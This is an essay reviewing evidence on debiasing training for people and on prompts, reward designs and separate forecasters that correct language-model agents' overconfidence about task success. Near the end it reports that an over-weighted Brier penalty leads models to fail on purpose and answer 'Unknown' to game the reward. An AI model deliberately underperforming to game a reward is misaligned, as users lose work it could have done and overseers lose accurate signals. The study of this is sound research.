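Some individual trials found much larger effects. In *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015), adults in Pittsburgh either played a computer game for about an hour or watched a 30-minute video. The US intelligence services' research agency funded the work and chose six biases that affect intelligence analysis.

The first experiment covered three of them:

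- confirmation bias
- the bias blind spot, which is believing oneself less biased than one's peers
- the fundamental attribution error, which is explaining people's behaviour by their character when the situation caused it

The second covered the other three:

- anchoring
- over-reliance on representativeness
- social projection, which is assuming that others think and feel as one does oneself

The six biases did not include the planning fallacy. The bias blind spot resembles overplacement, but no one in these experiments had to forecast their own success or finishing time.

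In the first game, the player searches for a missing neighbour and makes decisions that are likely to bring out each bias. After each of three levels, experts explain the biases, and the player gets practice problems and feedback on how biased their decisions in the game were. The video explains the same biases and suggests ways to avoid them, but gives no practice or feedback.

| Change in measured bias | Game | Video |
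|---|---|---|
| First experiment, immediately | −46% | −19% |
| First experiment, 8 weeks later | −35% | −20% |
| Second experiment, immediately | −32% | −26% |
| Second experiment, 12 weeks later | −24% | −19% |

Recognising biases and avoiding them turned out to be different skills. Immediately after the first experiment, people who had watched the video recognised biases better than people who had played the game (69 points out of 100 against 59), but they committed more of them. The game also reduced forms of confirmation bias that it hadn't taught. Eight weeks later, players did about as well on the untaught forms as on the taught ones.

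Everyone in these experiments received some training, so part of the improvement may have come from having taken a similar test before. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) describes a later experiment in which people who watched an unrelated video also became less biased over the following eight weeks. They improved less than people who played the games, so practice with the test probably explains only part of the effect. Practice may also be one reason these results look so much better than the average in Swaryandini and colleagues' review, which compared trained students with controls.

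*Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of a 40-minute lesson and group exercise with 71 people who assess threats such as floods and terrorism for a European government, and with 118 master's students. Confirmation bias fell in both groups. The analysts showed less of it to begin with, even on questions unrelated to their work. But the researchers tested people only immediately before and after the lesson, had no untrained group, and didn't check whether the analysts' risk assessments improved.

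A much longer course may have a more lasting effect. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning* (Bishop et al., 2026) studied a class in which students spent a semester learning rules of good reasoning. Students first committed themselves to each rule in cases where it seemed obviously right, then practised it in cases where people tend to overlook it. Compared with students in philosophy classes without this training, they showed smaller biases on every rule except the one against the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of bad luck makes good luck more likely. The differences were larger than 0.8 standard deviations and lasted up to 16 months, though some of the difference could come from the kinds of students who took each class.

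### Do people use the training when nobody reminds them?

Critics of such training have long objected that people apply it only when something reminds them that they are being tested. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested this objection in *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*. Business students in Paris could sign up to play the first of the two games. They also had to solve a case about a motor-racing team in one of their ordinary courses, and nobody told them it was connected to the game.

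The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The team can enter a race and risk an expensive engine failure, or withdraw at a guaranteed cost. One graph, of the temperatures at which engines failed, seems inconclusive. Only students who compare it with a second graph, of races without failures, can see that the engine will almost certainly fail in the cold. Of the 182 students who had already played the game, 58.8% chose to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who had not.

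The accepted manuscript describes the trained students as 29% less likely to make the wrong choice, but these shares give a 19% reduction. The shares differ by 13 percentage points, so training changed the decision of about one student in eight.

Students in the study by Sellier and colleagues chose their own training session, and those whose session fell before the case counted as trained, so the two groups weren't randomly assigned. More careful students might have signed up earlier, and the trained group scored somewhat higher on a short test of reflective thinking. The effect remained after the researchers adjusted for these scores and for grades. It also remained among the 94 students whose session fell within three days before or after the case, of whom 48% of the trained students and 73% of the untrained ones chose to race.

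The researchers found that the training's effect did not fade significantly with time. But of the 57 students who had trained more than six weeks earlier, 63.2% chose to race, only 9 points below the untrained group, and chance could easily produce that gap in a group this small. The experiment is therefore good evidence of an effect about a week after training, but weak evidence of one after six weeks.

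It is also unclear what the students had learned. Trained students gave fewer reasons for racing (an average of 1.45, compared with 2.07 among untrained students), but not significantly more reasons against it. They also didn't make more use of temperature in their written explanations, although it was the key to the right answer. Training that only made people more cautious would give the same results, because withdrawing was the right choice. Sellier and colleagues considered this and found that differences in confidence didn't explain the effect, but a person can be confident about a cautious decision. A second case in which the evidence favoured racing would test this explanation better.

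In a related objection, Korteling and colleagues suspect that the students learned a "trick", looking for evidence against a hypothesis, while their thinking otherwise stayed the same. But a trick is still useful if people remember to use it in an unfamiliar case without a reminder. Still, we can't assume that the same students would become better at forecasting their own work, because that calls for a different trick.

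Their more serious point is that there is little evidence. They found only 12 studies that followed people for at least two weeks, and 11 of these tested games or videos on much the same few biases. The racing case was the only test of transfer to a realistic task that met their criteria. PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* likewise notes that the result comes from a single field experiment and needs replication. Even that experiment took place in a classroom, and the students had nothing of their own at stake in the race.

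### Practice in calibration

In *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* (2015), Aczel, Bago and colleagues came closest to testing what matters for planning. They trained 100 Hungarian students on ten biases, including overconfidence and the planning fallacy, in sessions of about three hours, and compared them with 54 untrained students. Students heard an explanation and advice for each bias. For some biases, they also had to work out what several superficially different stories had in common, recall when they had made the same mistake, and plan how to avoid it.

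Four weeks later, the training had made no detectable difference to overconfidence. It reduced only a group of statistical errors, such as trusting small samples too much. The researchers didn't measure the planning fallacy because it didn't fit the format of their questionnaire. They measured each of the other biases with a single task, so the trial could easily have missed a modest improvement in overconfidence.

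Repeated practice with feedback has worked better. In 1980, the psychologists Lichtenstein and Fischhoff published two experiments on training people to state accurate probabilities. In the first, people made 200 probability judgements in each of 11 sessions and received detailed feedback after each session. They improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came from the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. The second experiment, with only three sessions, had similar results.

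One round of feedback may have been enough because it covered 200 answers. With that many, chance shifts a success rate by about 3.5 percentage points either way, so an average overconfidence of 10 points is easy to see. People almost never get such clear feedback on their own projects. Someone who finishes four large projects a year would need 50 years to collect 200 results, and by then both the person and the projects would have changed.

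Weather forecasters get daily feedback on whether it rained. Morewedge and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters give well-calibrated probabilities of rain but are overconfident about general knowledge. Good calibration in one field evidently doesn't guarantee it in another.

### Forecasting tournaments

The best evidence that a short lesson can improve real forecasts comes from the Good Judgment Project, a university team that competed in forecasting tournaments for the US intelligence services from 2011 to 2015. Each year, volunteers gave probabilities for some of 100 to 150 political and economic questions, such as whether Russia would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The team randomly assigned the volunteers to receive training or none. The training took no more than an hour and covered how to find comparable past cases, how to revise a forecast when new evidence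 arrives, when to average several estimates, and which biases to watch for.

| Tournament | Trained forecasters | Untrained forecasters | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12, lessons in probability | 119 | 152 | 10% |
| 2011–12, lessons in scenarios | 113 | 152 | 11% |
| 2012–13 | 205 | 194 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 97 | 116 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 131 | 102 | 7% |

The differences were statistically significant every year, and trained forecasters were still ahead at the end of each tournament, about nine months later. Training also reduced their overconfidence. A forecasting tournament is a far more demanding test than a questionnaire, because nobody knows the answers when people make their forecasts.

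A 10% improvement in Brier score is still modest, and it can leave most of a forecaster's bias in place. An agent that gives itself an 80% chance on every task and succeeds on 40% of them has a Brier score of 0.40. It could bring the score down by 10%, to 0.36, just by lowering its forecast to about 75%, and it would still be overconfident by about 35 points. The tournament forecasters started from a different position and may have improved in other ways.

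It is hard to tell which part of the lesson helped. In the final year, trained forecasters marked which principles they had used to explain a forecast. Those who marked the principle of looking at comparable cases were more accurate, which is encouraging for the outside view. But forecasters chose when to use it, and they may have done so on questions where good comparisons were easy to find. In the first year, lessons in scenarios worked just as well as lessons in probability. The scenario lessons taught people to question their assumptions and imagine the best and worst cases, which is closer to a careful inside view.

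Some of the benefit may also have come from extra effort. In the first year, trained people revised their forecasts more often, and people who revised more often were more accurate. A planner who has to state a budget before work begins can't improve it through later revisions.

There are two other reasons to be cautious about applying these results to plans. The team analysed only people who had answered more than 30 questions in a year, so the results cover only people who kept forecasting. The forecasters also had no control over the events and no reason to hope for a particular outcome, whereas people who forecast their own work often want to finish early.

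### The Center for Applied Rationality

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) teaches reasoning and practical planning in four-day workshops. It hopes to change how people run their lives, which is a broader aim than that of the other trials. In 2012 it ran a small randomised trial and found increases in emotional stability and in general self-efficacy, the belief that one can solve the problems one meets.

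For a larger study, CFAR surveyed people shortly before a workshop and again about a year later. *2015 Longitudinal Study* (Keys) reports the answers of 135 people, 69% of those who had completed the first survey. They were somewhat happier (by 0.19 standard deviations) and more conscientious (by 0.24). They reported finding a useful new technique every 59 days, compared with every 98 days before. Their income and working hours hadn't changed.

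The study found no change in biases, but it had little chance of detecting one. It tested calibration, anchoring, framing (being swayed by how a choice is presented) and a logic puzzle. To keep practice from affecting the results, CFAR gave each question to half the participants before the workshop and to the other half afterwards. This left so few answers that the first three biases didn't show up reliably even before the workshop. People did slightly better on the puzzle afterwards (43% correct against 34%), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

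The result closest to the planning fallacy is also the largest. People rated how often they planned specific tasks, thought about obstacles in advance, found out how others had fared with similar projects, and got the project done. Their average rating rose by 0.45 standard deviations, but nobody compared their plans with their finishing dates. Finding out how others fared is the outside view, so the result would be important if people really did it more often. However, Keys himself advises giving less weight to self-ratings like these. People who learn at the workshop that thinking about obstacles is a good idea may simply rate themselves higher.

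Without a control group, we can't tell how much people would have changed anyway. Keys defends the design by arguing that randomising would have required CFAR to find people who wanted to attend and then keep them away for a year, which would have been expensive and made the sample much smaller. He also argues that other explanations for the improvement are too weak. Conscientiousness normally rises by only about 0.03 standard deviations a year at the participants' age, and people who answered the second survey late reported about as much improvement as most of those who answered early.

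These checks make ordinary growing up an unlikely explanation. They do less to rule out that people sign up when they feel stuck and would have recovered without help. Against this, Keys relies partly on a poll of CFAR's staff, who thought on average that people arrive at a relatively good time in their lives. A waiting list might have been an easier way to test it. Many participants signed up months ahead, so CFAR could have randomly assigned some of them to a later workshop and compared the two groups before that workshop began. This would have measured the effect after a few months, though not after a year.

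The second study again found a rise in self-efficacy, of 0.16 standard deviations, but this could be a bad sign for overconfidence. More self-belief would improve the forecasts of people who had underrated their abilities and worsen the forecasts of those who had already overrated them. CFAR would need a working measure of calibration to tell which happened.

### Remedies aimed at the plan itself

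Some remedies change how people make one forecast without trying to improve their general judgement. The simplest is to recall past cases, but in Buehler and colleagues' tutorial experiment this helped only when students also connected those cases to the new assignment. *Backward planning*, a paper on predictions of completion time, adds that such methods suit only the fairly rare situations where a planner can easily find a class of comparable projects.

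People can divide a task into parts without any record of past tasks. In three scheduling experiments, people set aside significantly more time in total when they allotted time to each part of a task than when they allotted it to the whole task. Psychologists call this the segmentation effect. Rounding each part up to a convenient figure might have explained the effect, but it remained in the third experiment, where people marked the time on a line instead of giving a number.

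Segmentation raises time estimates whether or not they were too low. It helps a student who would otherwise allow three hours for a five-hour essay, but it would make estimates less accurate for a planner who already allows too much time, as most of the tested agents did for their running time.

The method had mixed results in experiments by Kruger and Evans and by Byram, even among people who do underestimate. According to *Backward planning*, it seems to work less well when the parts look easy or when the work is far in the future. The second condition is a serious limitation, since people plan large projects years in advance.

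Reference-class forecasting is the most formal of these methods. A planner chooses a set of comparable finished projects, works out how far each exceeded its estimate, and raises the new estimate accordingly. Suppose a city expects a tram line to cost $200 million, and ten earlier lines exceeded their estimates by 0, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 80 and 120%. The median overrun is 35%, so a budget of $270 million has an even chance of being enough. For an 80% chance, the city would need $320 million, because eight of the ten earlier lines exceeded their estimates by 60% or less.

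The city still has to decide which projects are comparable. If it drops the two worst as special cases, the median overrun falls to 25% and the budget to $250 million. A promoter who wants a low figure can therefore make the forecast optimistic again by choosing which projects to include.

*Backward planning* cites tests by Flyvbjerg and others in large construction projects as evidence that the method reduces overruns in time and cost. The evidence is promising, but smaller overruns don't necessarily mean cheaper projects. An overrun is the difference between the result and the forecast, so a higher forecast reduces it even if the project costs as much as before. A forecasting method should raise forecasts that are too low, and doing so lets a government reject projects that aren't worth their real price, but it doesn't make construction cheaper. It could even make construction more expensive,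 if contractors who know about the larger budget find ways to spend it.

### Changing the planner or changing the procedure

People can take training with them from one task to another, which is its one clear advantage over a procedure. A rule for tram budgets doesn't help someone plan a thesis. Morewedge and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that changing how people face a decision usually reduces bias in only one situation. The case for training therefore rests mainly on whether it transfers to new situations, and this is where the trials offer the least evidence.

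Within a single kind of task, a fixed procedure often does better than expert judgment. In parole decisions, staff evaluations and psychological testing, very simple mathematical models are more accurate than highly trained professionals. Aczel and colleagues describe a crude routine for estimating quantities, in which a person makes a guess, assumes that it is wrong, guesses again and takes the average. This can help without making the person any less biased, because the two guesses often fall on opposite sides of the truth.

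A procedure can also deal with dishonest forecasts, which training can't. If promoters understate costs to win approval, a course on the planning fallacy will teach them nothing new. An outside reviewer can adjust their figures using past overruns on comparable projects, without deciding whether the promoters were mistaken or lying. This works only if the reviewer, not the promoter, chooses the comparable projects.

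Paying people for accuracy or making them answer for their decisions can help those who already know how to do better. But people who don't know may try harder with the wrong method, and those who have to justify their decisions may put their effort into the justification instead of the decision.

Combining training with a correction to the planner's forecasts takes some care, because the training changes how much correction they need. Suppose a planner forecasts 10 days for jobs that take an average of 15, and her manager has learned to multiply her forecasts by 1.5, which corrects the average exactly. If she then takes a course that removes a quarter of her error, she will forecast 11.25 days. Her manager, still multiplying by 1.5, will allow almost 17 days, and the schedule will be too long until he works out a new factor from the jobs she has finished since the course.

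## Experiments on correcting agents by prompts and by training

Prompts have made language models somewhat less overconfident. Training has reduced their overconfidence much more, but mostly on tasks like those they were trained on. Anyone who uses an agent can change its prompt, but retraining it requires access to the model and a record of results.

### Warnings about bias

Cho and Koshiyama told GPT-5.4 that AI systems are often too optimistic and asked it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell by 3.6 points, from about 49.5% to 46%. The model's skew was +10 points, so they conclude that the warning removed about a third of the bias.

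That comparison is rough because the skew depends on estimates of both success and failure. A model that lowered its success estimates by 3.6 points and raised its failure estimates by 3.6 points would still have a skew of +10. The scenarios also have no known outcomes, so we can't tell whether the warning made the estimates more accurate.

A warning like this gives the direction of an error but not its size. An agent that is 5 points too optimistic and one that is 40 points too optimistic would read the same sentence, and neither could tell from it how far to adjust.

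Warnings about some biases can make a model's answers less accurate. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, tested prompts against four groups of biases in GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5, all now old models. The prompts greatly reduced the habit of picking whichever option comes first, raising a measure of independence from order by 40.5 points. But on biases of judgement, which include anchoring and neglect of base rates, accuracy fell by 4.4 points. A model may easily ignore the order of a list when told to, but a warning that its rules of thumb are unreliable doesn't give it another way to find the right probability.

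### Instructions to look for faults

Kaddour and colleagues required their reviewing agents to search a finished patch for bugs, edge cases and gaps before estimating whether it was correct.

| Ordinary review → bug-finding review | Overconfidence | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 39 → 26 points | 0.42 → 0.30 | 0.58 → 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55 → 40 points | 0.66 → 0.53 | 0.51 → 0.57 |
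| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34 → 20 points | 0.37 → 0.24 | 0.55 → 0.64 |

One failed patch for the Open Library website added a missing identifier to a list of fields. The ordinary reviewer saw that the new line followed the same pattern as the lines around it and estimated an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer read further, found that another function would still leave the identifier out, and estimated a 25% chance.

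Some improvements in the table may have come without discoveries like this, because anything that lowers an overconfident agent's forecasts improves its calibration. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far the forecasts fell on patches that worked and on patches that failed. GPT's fell by about the same amount on both, 11 points on working patches and 12 on failing ones. Claude's fell by 8 points on working patches and 16 on failing ones, and Gemini's by 5 and 18. Claude and Gemini seem to have found real faults, although with 100 tasks the differences could still be due to chance.

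For GPT, simple rescaling did better than the prompt. The researchers took the forecasts from the ordinary review and applied Platt scaling, which converts a forecast x into a new probability:

1 / (1 + e^(−(ax + b)))

The numbers a and b come from fitting the formula to known outcomes. This reduced GPT's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, whereas the error with the bug-finding prompt was 0.30. The formula worked because GPT's main error was in the overall level of its forecasts, and the correct level can be estimated directly from the outcomes.

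GPT's forecasts hardly distinguished good patches from bad ones, so a well-fitted formula must give nearly all of them a probability close to 35%. These probabilities are well calibrated, with an error of 0.01, but they don't help an engineer decide which patches to check. The error would probably be larger on 100 new tasks, because chance alone would typically move the success rate by about 5 points.

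The prompt needs no past outcomes, so a user can apply it to a new kind of task. But it costs more than twice as much as an ordinary review ($0.52 per patch against $0.23), and its forecasts are still poor. Claude's Brier score improved from 0.36 to 0.26, but a constant forecast of 27%, its actual success rate, would have scored 0.20.

A method that needs fewer resources worked almost as well for GPT. It takes the lower of two forecasts, one made before the work and one from the ordinary review, and it reduced GPT's calibration error to 0.32. It hardly helped Gemini, because nearly all of Gemini's forecasts before the work were 99%.

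The bug-finding prompt also made the three models agree less. Their forecasts fell on the same side of 50% for 44% of tasks, down from 87% for the forecasts made before the work. These shared predictions were right 38% of the time, up from 13%, so a user still could not rely on the models' agreement.

The prompt resembles an exercise in which planners imagine that their plan has failed and work out why. But the reviewers were looking at finished code, in which any faults already existed. Before the work starts, an agent can only list problems that might arise, and it still has to judge how likely each one is.

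### Records of past results

Reference-class forecasting would instead give the agent the results of comparable tasks. Cho and Koshiyama found that models repeat a base rate when the question states it, but that doesn't show that they would rely more on a record of past projects than on a detailed plan.

A model's own record is the most obvious reference class for its confidence. In *REHEARSE*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had models build such a record by playing a calibration game. The model answers 50 four-choice questions about common misconceptions and states its confidence c in each answer. It scores 30 × log₂(4c) points for a right answer and 30 × log₂(4(1 − c)/3) for a wrong one. At 90% confidence it gains 55 points if right and loses 87 if wrong, and at 99% it gains 60 or loses 187.

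If the model is right 60% of the time, it loses about 39 points per question on average by always stating 99% confidence, and gains about 12 by stating 60%.

After the game, the researchers put the record in front of each new question. It lists the model's answers, confidence and scores, and labels the model overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also told the model to think step by step. Averaged over four models and three sets of questions, the results were:

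| | Correct answers | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 63.5% | 0.311 |
| Game record only | 62.6% | 0.279 |
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 77.8% | 0.166 |
| Both | 77.4% | 0.130 |

Most of the improvement came from the reasoning, which has little to do with learning about one's own confidence. Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest model, got 13% of school maths problems right without reasoning and 82% with both changes. It became less overconfident mainly because its accuracy rose towards the confidence it stated. With the game record alone, which showed the model its own overconfidence, it got 12% right and its calibration error was still 0.77, so it remained close to certain of answers that were mostly wrong.

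The scoring rule seems to matter little. In one variant, a right answer earned c − 0.25 and a wrong answer lost the same amount. This isn't a proper scoring rule, though Fang and colleagues describe it as one. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected score is (2q − 1)(c − 0.25), so when q is above 50%, a model does best by stating the highest confidence allowed. Rewarding exaggeration should make models more overconfident if they learn from their scores. Yet in a test with two models and two sets of questions, the calibration error with this rule was only 0.011 higher on average.

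Ten rounds of the game also worked about as well as 50. Ten answers can show that a model is overconfident but not by how much, so the models may have been reacting more to the label "overconfident" than to the details of their record. If so, the game works as a personalized warning, which would also fit its small effect. The effect was similarly small for the models in Fang and colleagues' study that had the least to correct. With both changes, the calibration error of o3-mini, which was already fairly accurate, fell only from 0.101 to 0.087.

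### Rewards for accurate confidence

The ordinary right-or-wrong reward ignores the stated probability. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty:

reward = S − (q − S)²

Here S is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the model's stated probability of being right.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 35% of its tasks. If it states 73% confidence each time, as GPT-5.2-Codex did on average when it reviewed finished patches, the penalty averages 0.35 × 0.27² + 0.65 × 0.73² = 0.372. If it states 35%, the penalty averages 0.228. Subtracting these penalties from the average reward of 0.35 for success leaves −0.022 for the overconfident agent and 0.122 for the accurate one.

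A model might be expected to game this reward by answering wrongly on purpose and stating 0%, since that forecast is always correct. To see why this doesn't pay, write p for the true chance of success. The average reward is then:

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is smallest when q equals p, so the model should state its true chance of being right. The remaining term, p², grows with p, so the model should also give the answer most likely to be right. Failing on purpose earns 0, which is never better than p².

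Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They sometimes removed the relevant paragraphs so that high confidence would not always be justified. They then tested the model on six other sets of questions.

| | Correct, training task | Calibration error, training task | Correct, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
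|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained with the ordinary reward must have stated close to 100% confidence on almost everything, because its accuracy and calibration error add up to 1 on the training task and almost exactly 1 on the others, and its AUROC was 0.50 on both. This is to be expected when the reward depends only on whether the answer is right.

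The penalty removed nearly all of the error on the training task, with almost no loss of accuracy, and about half of the error on other tasks. The trained model's confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent, with an AUROC of 0.69 on the training task and 0.68 on the others. But on unfamiliar questions the model sometimes assigned high confidence to contradictory answers, so that its probabilities added up to more than 100%.

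Prompting reduced calibration error much less than training with the penalty did. When the researchers told the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a probability, its calibration error on the training task fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the penalty had an error of 0.09 even when they told it to skip the analysis.

If the penalty is weighted too heavily, a model can score higher by failing on purpose. When developers multiply the penalty by k, an honest model with a chance of success p scores p − kp(1 − p) on average. With k at 2 and p at 35%, that is 0.35 − 0.455 = −0.105, so the model would do better to fail on purpose, state 0% and score 0. With this weight, giving up gives a higher average score whenever the chance of success is below 50%.

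*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) showed that models learn to do this. With k at 2, a 3-billion-parameter model tested on a version of the same multi-paragraph questions got 53% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones right, compared with 63% and 21% under the ordinary reward. It sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Its accuracy fell to almost zero on one set of maths problems but barely changed on another. With k at 1, accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training. When the reward contained only the Brier penalty and nothing for success, the model got almost every question wrong.

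This would be a serious risk for agents with hard tasks. The three agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested succeeded on 22 to 35% of their tasks, so a penalty with twice the weight would have rewarded them for giving up on most of the work. Answering "Unknown" is honest, and some users would prefer it to a wrong answer, but a model that gives up also misses the hard questions it would have got right.

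Tan and colleagues also designed some rewards that punish overestimates more than equally large underestimates, and others that do the opposite. Models trained on the first kind tended to be less overconfident than models trained on the second. A developer could use the first kind if users lose more from a failed project than from a missed opportunity, although the forecasts would no longer be equally likely to be too high or too low.

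### Training on the outcome of a whole task

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* describes training that scores an agent's confidence at every step against the result of the whole run, because an agent, unlike a model answering a question, can take many sensible steps and still fail. The agent states its chance c of eventually succeeding, and the reward for each forecast is 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails.

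The researcher first trained Qwen2.5-7B on recorded runs in three simple environments: household chores, text adventures and online shopping. The AUROC of its step-by-step forecasts rose from 0.46–0.58, which is near chance, to 0.68–0.85.

Part of this gain has little to do with foresight. A formula that used only the number of steps so far and the length of the agent's output reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86, beating the trained agent on chores and text adventures. After statistical correction for both factors, the trained agent's AUROC was still 0.63 to 0.81, while the untrained agent's was close to 0.5. In the shopping test, the untrained model gave its confidence in the required form only 8% of the time, and each missing forecast counted as 50%. Some of the improvement there may come from the model learning to give a forecast at all.

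In a second experiment, the agent trained on its own live attempts at household chores, with six attempts per task. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Its average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Failed runs last much longer than successful ones, so only 6% of steps belonged to successful runs. Much of the improvement therefore came from the agent learning that it usually fails.

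The agent's confidence also became better at separating runs that would succeed from runs that would fail. Over the first three steps, when the length of the run can't yet help predict the outcome, its AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Of the 10% of early steps where the agent was most confident, 56 to 66% led to success, compared with 49% before training. It completed about as many tasks as before.

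The agent learned which tasks it tends to fail. It got no better at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task, but few tasks had both kinds, so the test could have missed a modest improvement. A similar experiment in text adventures did find some improvement of this kind in the first three steps. Knowing which tasks an agent will fail helps users decide what to delegate, but to stop a bad run early and start again, they need to know how the current attempt is going.

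An agent that gives a forecast at every step also needs a way to combine its forecasts. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares using the last forecast, the average and the lowest. Using the lowest makes sense if one bad step can ruin the run. In tests on chores and online shopping, one of the paper's methods gave the best calibration by reducing overconfidence. Another gave the best Brier scores in these tests by making the agent reflect when it was unsure.

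### Training forecasts of the remaining budget

Lin and colleagues trained models to forecast how much of a budget they still needed. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and then reinforcement learning. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B was right 25.5% of the time about whether a run of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban could still succeed. Supervised fine-tuning alone raised this to about 90%.

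Lin and colleagues conclude that the model already had the ability and only needed to learn how to express it. The starting figure of 25.5% partly supports this, because it is well below chance and a model that is wrong so consistently has a simple error to correct. But longer fine-tuning also made the model declare more runs impossible. If most runs in the test failed, part of the gain could come from learning that failure was common.

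Forecasting an amount was harder. The share of ranges that contained the true remaining budget rose from 10.5% to 47% after both stages of training. The width of the ranges in the training examples made a large difference:

| Width of example ranges | Ranges containing the true value | Typical error of the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the remaining budget | 26% | 45% |
| 100 tokens | 47% | 49% |
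| 1,000 tokens | over 90% | 170% |

A developer can reach almost any hit rate by teaching the model to give wider ranges, but those ranges may be too wide to plan with.

Reinforcement learning without fine-tuning failed completely. The model either declared every task impossible or gave answers in an invalid format. Both responses avoid a forecast, much like the "Unknown" answers that an excessive Brier penalty produced.

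The skill carried over poorly to other tasks. When the researchers trained a model on Sokoban and tested it on searching for information, or the reverse, it earned only 17 to 36% of the reward it had earned on its training task. These percentages are a rough measure because the tasks differ in difficulty. The hit rate, or the share of a model's ranges that contain the true value, is a clearer one. After training on the search task, Qwen2.5-7B had a hit rate of 56.7% on that task and 0% on Sokoban.

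We learn less from the two models that were trained on Sokoban and tested on search. Their ranges had never contained the true value on Sokoban either, so they must have earned most of their reward there by recognizing impossible tasks. They had not learned to estimate amounts, so they had no such skill to transfer to search.

### A separate forecaster

Developers can also leave the agent as it is and train a separate model to judge it. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, call their version Holistic Trajectory Calibration. A language model assigns a probability to every possible token before it writes one. A low probability for the chosen token is a sign of uncertainty, and an agent's trajectory contains thousands of these signs.

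The method condenses them into 48 numbers. These describe how sure the model was at the first and last steps, how much its certainty varied within a step or changed between steps, and how long the run was. A formula multiplies each number by a weight, adds them up and converts the total into a probability of success. The method learns the weights from runs with known results, and a few hundred runs are enough.

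| Stated confidence → separate forecaster | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 0.121 → 0.068 | 0.66 → 0.75 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.454 → 0.102 | 0.59 → 0.71 |
| Expert questions in many fields (Humanity's Last Exam) | 0.656 → 0.031 | 0.61 → 0.64 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the forecaster's calibration error fell by 95%, but it hardly improved at telling right answers from wrong ones. It had mostly learned that the agent rarely gets these questions right. On the other two tests, it also became clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

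A forecaster's weights can work on a new task if it is similar enough to the training task. A forecaster trained on short factual questions did slightly better on the multi-paragraph questions than one trained on those questions. But on graduate-level science, the forecaster trained on short questions had a calibration error of 0.304, three times that of a forecaster trained for that task.

The most informative case is a forecaster trained on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, and tested on Humanity's Last Exam. Its AUROC was 0.645, compared with 0.644 for a forecaster trained on the second exam itself, but its calibration error was 0.504 instead of 0.031. The agent's signs of hesitation were related to failure in the same way on both exams, so the forecaster ranked answers just as well on the new one. But the agent's success rate was different, and the forecaster could not infer that from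 the hesitation. A user could correct most of the calibration error by checking a modest number of results on the new task.

Zhang and colleagues also trained one forecaster on seven sets of questions and tested it on GAIA, a set of practical tasks for AI assistants that require planning and tools. It had the lowest calibration error of all the methods, 0.118, but its Brier score of 0.245 was barely better than the 0.25 it would have got by predicting 50% every time. A forecaster can therefore be well calibrated on a new task and still give users almost no help.

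The method needs the token probabilities, which not every developer makes available. It also needs care with the step where the agent submits its work, because the probabilities there mainly reflect that the run is over. Mammen and colleagues left that step out when they compared the method with their own.

### A general habit or a skill for each task

Rationality training is meant to teach people habits of judgement that they can apply to new problems. The best evidence that a model can learn something similar comes from Damani and colleagues. They trained a model to state its uncertainty on one kind of question, and it then ranked its answers to six other kinds by confidence almost as well. Simply lowering its stated confidence on every answer would not have achieved this, because the model had to distinguish more certain answers from less certain ones on questions unlike those in its training.

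But all of those tasks were questions with short answers. Transfer from one budget task to another was much worse, and even Damani and colleagues' model had seven times as much calibration error on new tasks as on its training task. A sense of doubt seems to carry over between similar tasks, but knowledge of how often the agent succeeds doesn't. That knowledge depends on the task, so it has to come from results and no habit of reasoning could supply it. People have the same limitation, as with the weather forecasters who are well calibrated only about rain.

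Other evidence also counts against a single habit of sound judgement. Huang and colleagues cut the share of biased responses by 26 to 32% by changing a model's internal activity as it answered. Correcting biases of judgement took a strong change in the early layers of the network, while correcting social biases took a gentle change in the middle layers. In Qwen, the change that corrected biases of judgement lowered performance on other tests by up to 19 points. If all of these biases came from one general habit, one change should have corrected them together.

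Most tested agents overestimate their chances of success and underestimate how many tokens they will use, but they overestimate their running time. An agent that learned to be more pessimistic about everything would improve its first two forecasts and make the third worse. To plan well, it has to learn the direction of each error separately.

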